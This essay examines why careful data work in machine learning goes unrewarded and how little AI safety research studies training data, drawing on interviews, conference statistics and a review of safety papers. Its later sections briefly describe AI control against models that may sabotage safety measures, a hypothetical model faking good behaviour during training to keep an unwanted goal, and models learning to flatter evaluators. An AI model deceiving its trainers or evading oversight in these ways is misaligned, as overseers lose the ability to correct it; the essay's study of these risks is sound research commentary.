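Rewards conflict when the people collecting data gain nothing from collecting it well. In one wildlife project, field workers often forgot to reset a GPS app, which then recorded their position every hour instead of every five minutes and made the data useless. Documentation also affects whether data stays usable. A medical robotics team lost four months of data because collaborators changed its format without understanding the context. A team studying marine life in Nordic waters kept such thorough field notes that a record of when they had stopped for lunch later saved a large part of their dataset.

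The regional differences probably reflect where the data came from. American participants mostly started from existing sources such as satellite images, while most of the others had to collect data from scratch with the help of nurses, farmers or rangers, which created more chances for conflict with their partners. But the groups are small. The figures for conflicting rewards represent eight of 14 people in Africa and two of 16 in the United States.

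Sambasivan and colleagues blame the cascades largely on a culture that undervalues data. This fits the last two triggers better than the first, since wind can move a camera even when the team values data, but a careful team should notice the movement sooner. The teams with the fewest cascades monitored incoming data, kept clear documentation and worked closely with experts and field partners throughout.

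### A model that missed most of the poaching

One team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, so that patrols could go there first. They trained it on records of earlier attacks and put it to use. The patrollers then told them that the predicted locations were wrong. The team investigated with the patrollers and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data.

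The patrollers were already short of resources. If they had followed the model, they might have concentrated on a few areas and left poachers free to work elsewhere.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem, because the test data would have had the same gap as the training data. Suppose poachers strike 100 times in a year but the records include only 30 of these attacks, mostly near roads. The team trains the model on 20 recorded attacks and tests it on the other ten. It predicts nine of them, an apparent success rate of 90 per cent. But if the model predicts 27 of the 30 recorded attacks and only ten of the 70 unrecorded ones, its real rate is 37 per cent.

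The patrollers could have pointed out the gap before anyone trained a model. But in most of the projects Sambasivan's team heard about, engineers used experts to collect data or find out what had gone wrong, and seldom involved them in between.

### Papers, jobs and promotions

The most familiar explanation for this neglect is that the field rewards work on models. Participants told Sambasivan and colleagues that a new model can lead to a publication, citations and a job, while improvements to data are hard to track and so hard to reward. Startups were also under pressure to move fast because their clients expected "magic" from AI, and some teams tuned their models to impress in demonstrations.

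Publication counts support this independently of the interviews. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, Vanschoren and Yeung wrote that fewer than five accepted papers a year at NeurIPS had focused on proposing new datasets. They attributed this partly to reviewing rules designed for papers about algorithms, such as the requirement that authors stay anonymous, which is difficult when their dataset is already public. The same incentives affect everyone who publishes at such conferences, including many AI safety researchers.

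Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, heard similar complaints several years after the Google interviews. Between November 2023 and March 2024, they interviewed 30 people who had each made at least one dataset meant to be fair. Some participants took "fair" to mean that the dataset represented many groups, and others took it to mean that they had treated workers well or made the data openly available. One participant called data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research".

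Sony, the company behind FHIBE, funded this study and employed several of its authors. The participants had also chosen to work on data, so they may be unusually sensitive to a lack of recognition. But they had done the work anyway, so while poor rewards may explain why few people do careful data work, some will still do it out of conviction.

### Scores for models and none for data

A team can measure a model's accuracy in minutes and compare it with other teams' results, but there is no agreed measure of dataset quality. Teams therefore judge their data by the accuracy of the finished system, when fixing the data is expensive. *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) recommends developing standard measures of how completely and accurately data represents its subject. The poaching records would have scored badly on such a measure, but calculating the score would have required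 some independent knowledge of where the poaching happened.

This explanation needs qualification, because DataPerf and DataComp do score data by how well models trained on it perform. That works when the organisers have a trustworthy test, such as a set of photographs with correct labels. The poaching team had no such test. Practitioners lack a way to check data against the world when all their information about the world comes from that data.

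Reviewers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, which can be worse than having no measure at all. Several curators Zhao's team interviewed wanted annotators from different backgrounds precisely because they would disagree, for instance about what is offensive. Settling each case by majority vote removes the minority's view from the labels, but if the curator keeps the disagreement, reviewers may conclude that the data is poor.

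Conference organisers have also had trouble judging dataset papers. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) explains that these papers are less often "technically incorrect" than papers about methods, and that their value is a matter of opinion. A dataset that fills a gap in a small field may be worth as much as one for a popular problem. The organisers thought this made reviewers' scores higher and closer together, so they had senior reviewers rank the papers and justify the low-scoring ones in writing.

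### Datasets as infrastructure

Hutchinson and colleagues compare datasets with computer networks and data centres, which people take for granted until they break. They describe a vicious circle. Once researchers adopt a dataset as a benchmark, they treat it as fixed and focus on the differences between the models they test on it. Few people then see a reason to document the dataset, and the lack of documentation makes the work behind it even less visible.

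They argue this mainly by analogy, but it fits ImageNet, whose insulting categories lasted about ten years. Even dataset reviewers do not always look at the data. When NeurIPS surveyed the reviewers of its 2025 dataset papers, 11 per cent of the 155 who replied said they had judged the papers without inspecting the data directly.

### Courses that start from clean data

Students usually learn machine learning on small, tidy datasets that someone else has prepared. They practise choosing and training models, but not deciding what to record, writing instructions for annotators or coping with a broken sensor. A health practitioner in West Africa told Sambasivan and colleagues, "In real life, we never see clean data." An American academic in the same study said computer scientists never receive training in data collection. Many of the Indian and African participants had taught themselves machine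 learning after a computer science degree, and the materials they used had the same gap. Hutchinson's team adds that the leading textbooks give data little or no space.

Better material exists, but it doesn't always reach the people who need it. Zhao and colleagues found that even curators of fair datasets knew little about the published guidance, much of which had appeared at conferences outside machine learning.

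Poor teaching convincingly explains why practitioners lack data skills. It explains the low status of data work less well, because universities tend to teach what a field already values. A course on data collection would help students avoid mistakes like the poaching team's, but it would not get them a job if employers still hired people for their work on models.

### Cost

Good data is expensive, and 74 per cent of the Google study's participants had to collect some of it from scratch. Clients and funders were reluctant to pay, particularly in India and Africa. One curator in Zhao's study offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label scans and still struggled to find them. Another spent two years downloading files by hand because the source did not allow automatic collection. Money for maintenance was even harder to find.

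*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how slowly such work can go. Before Myanmar's 2020 election, the team recruited and trained eight Burmese speakers, drew up a definition of hate speech suited to the country and wrote guidelines in two languages. Their dataset had 226 hateful posts. Facebook's terms did not allow the team to share it, so other researchers could reuse the procedure but not the data.

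Data work may lack prestige more because its benefits come late than because it is expensive. Training a large model also costs a fortune, but it impresses people and produces a score within weeks. Checking data may prevent a failure that would have appeared two or three years later. By then the engineers may have moved on, and nobody gets credit for preventing the failure.

### The people who collect and label data

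Much of the data work falls to people outside the engineering team. Sambasivan and colleagues heard of nurses, patrollers and farmers who had to record data on top of their normal duties, often without adequate pay. A health worker in India told one startup founder that they earned 3,000 rupees a month no matter how well they did the data work. In a few projects, field workers made data up.

Higher pay helps only if it rewards collecting the data a project needs. Some projects offered large payments for data and got too much of one kind, which skewed the dataset. One Indian health practitioner got better results by showing field partners the quality of their data as they entered it, because they could see and correct their own mistakes.

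Commercial annotators also often earn little. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) compares American contractors paid $15 an hour for work on ChatGPT with Kenyan workers paid less than $2 an hour for similar tasks for the same client. The Kenyan workers' tasks included sorting descriptions of murder, torture and child sexual abuse. Buyers who want annotators to be paid fairly cannot always check what they earn. A curator in Zhao's study never found out because the vendor kept its annotators' pay confidential.

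Low pay probably reinforces the belief that data work needs no skill. The poaching case suggests that the work does take skill, since the patrollers spotted an error that the engineers had missed. Sambasivan and colleagues recommend sharing the rewards, for example by naming field partners and experts as co-authors. That might give someone like the health worker a reason to care about the result, although higher pay would probably matter more to them.

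### What has changed since 2021

A few datasets have made their creators famous, and the paper that introduced ImageNet is among the most cited in AI. These are rare exceptions to the claim that the field does not reward data work. A curator in Zhao's study said that most public datasets go unused and that a small elite of universities with close ties to industry creates the popular ones. Citation counts also reflect a dataset's popularity more than the care taken in making it. Researchers kept using data from DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after their creators had withdrawn them.

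NeurIPS tried to change the rewards for data work in 2021 by opening a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Vanschoren and Yeung cited the Google study in the opening sentence of their announcement of the track. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, they report that the track accepted 174 of 484 submissions in its first year. Submissions reached 987 in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025.

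Machine learning as a whole was growing too. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), submissions to the main track more than doubled in five years, from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Submissions to the datasets track grew faster, quadrupling in four years. By 2025 the datasets track received about one paper for every eleven in the main track.

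Papers from the track have appeared in the conference's main proceedings since 2022. In 2024 the track accepted 25.3 per cent of submissions, compared with 25.8 per cent for the main track. A young researcher can now build a publication record on datasets, which was hardly possible in 2020. This is the clearest evidence that rewards have changed, although some of these papers might otherwise have appeared elsewhere.

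The new rewards favour datasets used mainly to test models. NeurIPS reports that 84 per cent of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation. Someone who spends a year correcting an old training set has less to submit. Few of the 2025 submissions used the available format for documenting how the data was collected and what biases it might have. Some authors also complained that reviewers still preferred new methods to practical value.

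In 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets". The track still accepts training data, but authors must now explain how others should assess the models built with it, and a large collection released without a stated purpose may be out of scope. This requirement is sensible, and it might have prompted the poaching team to think about how to check their predictions. But the change also makes evaluation the track's main subject, so researchers who collect or repair data still have to justify their work by what it shows about models.

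xAI's lawsuit over its datasets suggests that companies now value data more openly, but a company can value its data and still pay low wages to the people who label it.

The Google interviews took place before large language models came into general use, and only five of the 53 participants worked mainly on language. Most participants had to gather enough examples to train a model for one task. Today, a team could often adapt a general-purpose model with far fewer examples, which would reduce the cost of collection. A team working on poaching would still need to find out whether most of the poaching was missing from its records. It would also depend on the data used to train the general-purpose model, which the developer might not let it see.

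## How much AI safety research concerns data, and why not more

AI safety researchers have the same career incentives as other machine-learning researchers, and they too publish much less about data than about models. As a rough count, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists four papers on filtering training data for the year to 30 November 2025, and 44 on sparse coding, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. But it also estimates that more than 500 people were adjusting models through their outputs, mostly after pretraining. That work uses a lot of data, so the size of the gap depends on what counts as data work.

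### A rough census

The Arb team collected more than 3,000 links to preprints, forum posts and other publications. They used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, then sorted the rest by hand and kept about 800. They spent about two hours on each topic and say they are specialists in almost none of them.

The review covers technical work meant to stop future AI systems from causing large unintended harm. It leaves out subjects such as misuse, policy and legislation, and audits of hospital software or face datasets are far outside its scope. The boundary is not strict, since the review includes *Deep Ignorance*, which aimed to prevent misuse.

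The table shows the entries closest to data work, with two others for comparison. Staff numbers are estimates of full-time equivalents.

| Topic | Papers listed | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | 4 | 10–50 |
| Defending against data poisoning | 3 | 5–20 |
| Quality of human feedback and other alignment data | 5 | 20–50 |
| Effects of text about AI on models | 4 | 1–10 |
| Synthetic data for alignment | 8 | 50–150 |
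| Data attribution | 12 | 30–60 |
| Emergent misalignment | 17 | 10–50 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 |
| Adjusting models through their outputs | 18 | Over 500 |

The first three topics are data work by any definition, and they have 12 papers in total. The review groups them with the next two under "Better data", which has 24 papers, or about 3 per cent of all the links. Adding data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples, brings the total to 36. Research on emergent misalignment also studies how small datasets affect a model, and including it brings the total to 53, more than sparse coding has.

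The answer depends heavily on how the last row is counted. The review's papers on post-training include work that improves data, such as collecting better human judgements of a model's answers, and work that improves the training procedure, such as finding a better way to learn from the same judgements. The review does not divide the 500 staff between these two kinds of work, so data work could be a small specialism or one of the field's largest activities.

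The counts are also rough. The review lists only "some outputs" for each topic, and a paper can appear under more than one. A reader found that three links in one entry had invented titles, though they led to real papers. The review's page on data quality for alignment lists five papers, but one is a theoretical argument about how models learn, not a study of human feedback. Such errors matter in an entry with five papers, but they could hardly explain a difference between four papers and 44.

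Other surveys define the field differently. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews mainly peer-reviewed papers and considers risks from a system's design to its decommissioning. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measures safety and ethics research separately across 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. A fairness audit of a dataset could count as safety research in the first survey and ethics research in the second, but would not appear in Arb's review.

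### What pretraining experiments cost

Researchers studying sparse coding can use a model that another team has trained, but testing a pretraining filter requires training a new model on the filtered text. Each model took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to produce results.

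Computing requirements are a good explanation for the shortage of papers on filtering, but a poor one for the shortage of other research on data. Tice's team got much of the benefit of their good examples from an extra stage of 1 billion tokens, added after the original 550 billion. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, that stage needs about 36 processor-hours instead of 20,000. Filtering can't be left until such a late stage, because the model has already learned from the unwanted text by then. Studying how people label data requires no pretraining, yet only five papers cover that topic.

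### Who can get the models and the data

Few people outside the large companies can train a language model from scratch, although it is getting easier. Tice and colleagues used donated computing time, and free software and datasets meant they didn't have to write their own training system or collect web pages. They also reused a model from *Deep Ignorance* as their unfiltered baseline. Kyle O'Brien worked on both projects, which suggests that few researchers do this work. Only the companies can find out whether the results hold for the best commercial models.

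Secrecy affects interpretability research too, because companies keep the parameters of their best models private. Interpretability researchers can still download and examine strong open-weight models, but most of these come without their training data. Arb Research describes the leading Chinese companies, which make many of these models, as "mostly open weights and closed data". A researcher can therefore look for a sign of deception inside such a model but cannot trace it to the documents that caused it.

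This explains the gap between data work and interpretability better than secrecy in general does, but it doesn't explain why so few researchers run experiments on existing open datasets, such as the DataComp-LM text that Tice's team used.

### The belief that post-training sets behaviour

Tice and colleagues argue that researchers who work on post-training assume pretraining produces a capable but fairly neutral model, which acquires its values later. If so, there is little reason to worry about the pretraining data. Arb Research says people who work on post-training make a similar assumption, that "alignment is a superficial feature". Its review lists 16 papers on adjusting models after pretraining and only two on adjusting them during pretraining.

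These are other people's accounts of what post-training researchers believe, and there is a simpler reason to work on post-training. A developer can change the post-training data, see the result and try again without repeating pretraining. Researchers could prefer post-training for that reason even if they thought pretraining mattered just as much.

The assumption itself now looks doubtful. Tice and colleagues cite research showing that models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining. But in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment, changing 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples overrode most of what a model had learned from earlier documents. Neither pretraining nor later training seems to determine a model's behaviour alone.

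### Safety and ethics as separate fields

Another explanation is that safety researchers saw data as a fairness problem for other researchers to handle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 paper, set out five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervision that can keep up with complex systems, safe exploration, and conditions that differ from those in training. The last concerns the limits of training data, but none concerns how to choose that data. Meanwhile, ethics researchers were auditing datasets for bias, as in *Gender Shades*.

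The two fields also disagree about priorities. Some ethics researchers argue that speculation about future catastrophes takes money and attention from people AI already harms. Critics answer from an engineering standpoint that demands for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into changes to a model.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are by searching 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety and ethics terms. They kept 6,442 papers after a language model checked the matches. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field.

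That figure probably overstates the divide. The researchers assigned authors to a field by the terms in their papers, so co-authors were more likely to get the same label. Linking papers that share an author avoids this problem. By that measure, 71.2 per cent of links connected papers in the same field, and fewer than half of the links from safety papers led to other safety papers. About half of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both fields.

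Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect safety and ethics. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors appear on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields. But when the researchers assigned the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, not from the split between fields.

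The study is decent evidence that the fields are partly separate, but it did not look specifically at research on data, and it left out preprints and forum posts, where a lot of safety work appears. Ideas can also spread between the fields without joint papers. For example, Tice and colleagues cite the audit of C4 by Dodge's team when they question filtering out toxic text. The split may explain why safety researchers came late to data, but it is a weaker explanation for why they do so little work on it now.

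### Work that companies do not publish

Arb's review uses only public information, so it may miss work on training data done inside companies. It lists about one paper for every one or two people working on sparse coding, but one for every six to 19 working on synthetic data and one for every 28 or so adjusting models through their outputs. The staff numbers are guesses, but differences this large suggest that a lot of work on training data never becomes a paper.

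Companies' own documents support this reading. OpenAI built filters against dangerous scientific text for GPT-4o, which it released more than a year before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. The company also has a Pretraining Safety team, for which it advertised a job designing "data curation strategies" and detecting unsafe behaviour when it first appears in a model.

Companies may also do relevant work that they don't regard as safety research. Arb estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of five large AI companies. Engineers outside those teams presumably make many of the decisions about pretraining data. An engineer who removes low-quality web pages to improve a model's test scores may also change how the model treats its users, without measuring that change.

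The census therefore almost certainly undercounts data work, though a job advertisement describes only what a company hopes to do. Unpublished work is also of limited use to the field, because other developers can't build on it.

### Whether alignment needs a science of data

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that researchers cannot reliably align AI until they understand how training data shapes what a model learns. They start from the premise that two models can fit the same data equally well by different methods. For example, one assistant might learn to follow its developer's rules, while another learns to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. The two give different answers only when an evaluator is wrong, which may not happen until people are using the system.

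The researchers think most alignment methods, including fine-tuning and learning from human preferences, work by changing the data a model learns from. Developers use these methods to steer a model towards the intended solution, but can't predict which solution it will find. The researchers therefore consider tests of behaviour insufficient, since tests can't cover every situation that arises when a system is widely used.

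Even data that favours the intended solution may not produce it. The researchers show this with singular learning theory, the statistician Sumio Watanabe's mathematical account of how systems such as neural networks learn. Suppose a simple solution fits the data slightly worse than a complex one. Let *a* be the simple solution's extra error per example, *b* its advantage in simplicity and *n* the number of examples. Leaving out smaller terms, the theory gives:

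log(odds in favour of the simple solution) = *b* log *n* − *an*

The simple solution is more probable as long as *n*/log *n* is less than *b*/*a*. If *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 10, the more accurate solution becomes more probable after about 9,100 examples. If the examples never distinguish between the two solutions, *a* is zero and the simple one remains more probable however many examples the developer adds. A developer who worries that a model has learned to flatter its evaluators therefore needs examples in which flattery and honesty lead to different answers.

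The formula describes Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible solution, whereas developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting one set of parameters. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small models moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one during training, much as the theory predicts. But the simpler solution worked on new problems, while the more complex one memorised the training examples, so a preference for simplicity can help as well as harm.

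The researchers recommend interpretability work, to find out what a model has learned, and a science of how patterns in data affect behaviour. Their argument therefore supports some of the research on sparse coding as well as more research on data. Someone could accept it without concluding that the field's priorities are badly wrong.

They also consider the objection that trial and error has worked so far. They reply that engineers built the first steam engines by trial and error too, but needed a theory of heat once higher pressures began to cause fatal accidents. The comparison is a fair warning about more powerful systems, but it also shows that people can use a technology for a long time before they understand it. They have a weaker answer to the objection that the necessary understanding is out of reach, which they concede is "quite plausible".

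### The case for later training and oversight

Researchers who doubt that anyone will soon understand how data shapes a model tend to prefer safeguards that work without such understanding. One such approach, AI control, assumes that a model may be trying to defeat its safety measures, and looks for ways to get useful work from it anyway. A second system might check code the model writes for sabotage. Arb lists 22 papers on control. If these methods work, a developer can catch bad behaviour without knowing which training documents caused it.

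Reinforcement learning strengthens this view, because the model produces much of its own training data and nobody can inspect all of it in advance. Pepin Lehalleur's team acknowledge that any theory of data must address this problem. OpenAI's midtraining experiment also gives some support to the emphasis on later training. After the models had trained on reasoning tasks, good and bad documents about AI had similar effects on most of its realistic tests.

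Tice and colleagues offer a reason to work on pretraining anyway, though they haven't tested it. A model might acquire an unwanted goal early in post-training, realise that developers are training it, and pretend to behave well so that they don't change the goal. Later training could then reward the pretence. A model that starts post-training closer to the intended values might be less likely to acquire such a goal.

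Whether training data or oversight deserves more effort depends partly on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own model can rely more on oversight, while the choice of training data matters much more for an open-weight model.

### Signs of growing interest

"Better data" was a new section in Arb's 2025 review. That partly reflects a more thorough search, since the review had about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before. But Rathi and Radford, Maiwald's team, Glarou and Jaggi, and Li and Tang's team all published experiments on filtering in 2026, already matching the four papers Arb listed under filtering for the previous year. Tice and colleagues also presented their work at ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The whole field is growing by about 20 per cent a year, on Arb's estimate, so more papers on data do not necessarily mean a larger share of the research.

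The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives training data its own section and says that choosing pretraining data carefully can build strong safeguards into a model. It recommends filtering as a priority for biological security, child safety and open-weight models. It also calls for research on tracing harmful behaviour to particular training examples.

Its most practical proposal is that developers share filters for material such as weapons instructions and child sexual abuse images. No company gains a commercial advantage from training on this material, so competitors have little reason to keep such filters secret. Sharing would let smaller developers use filters they could not afford to build and test themselves.
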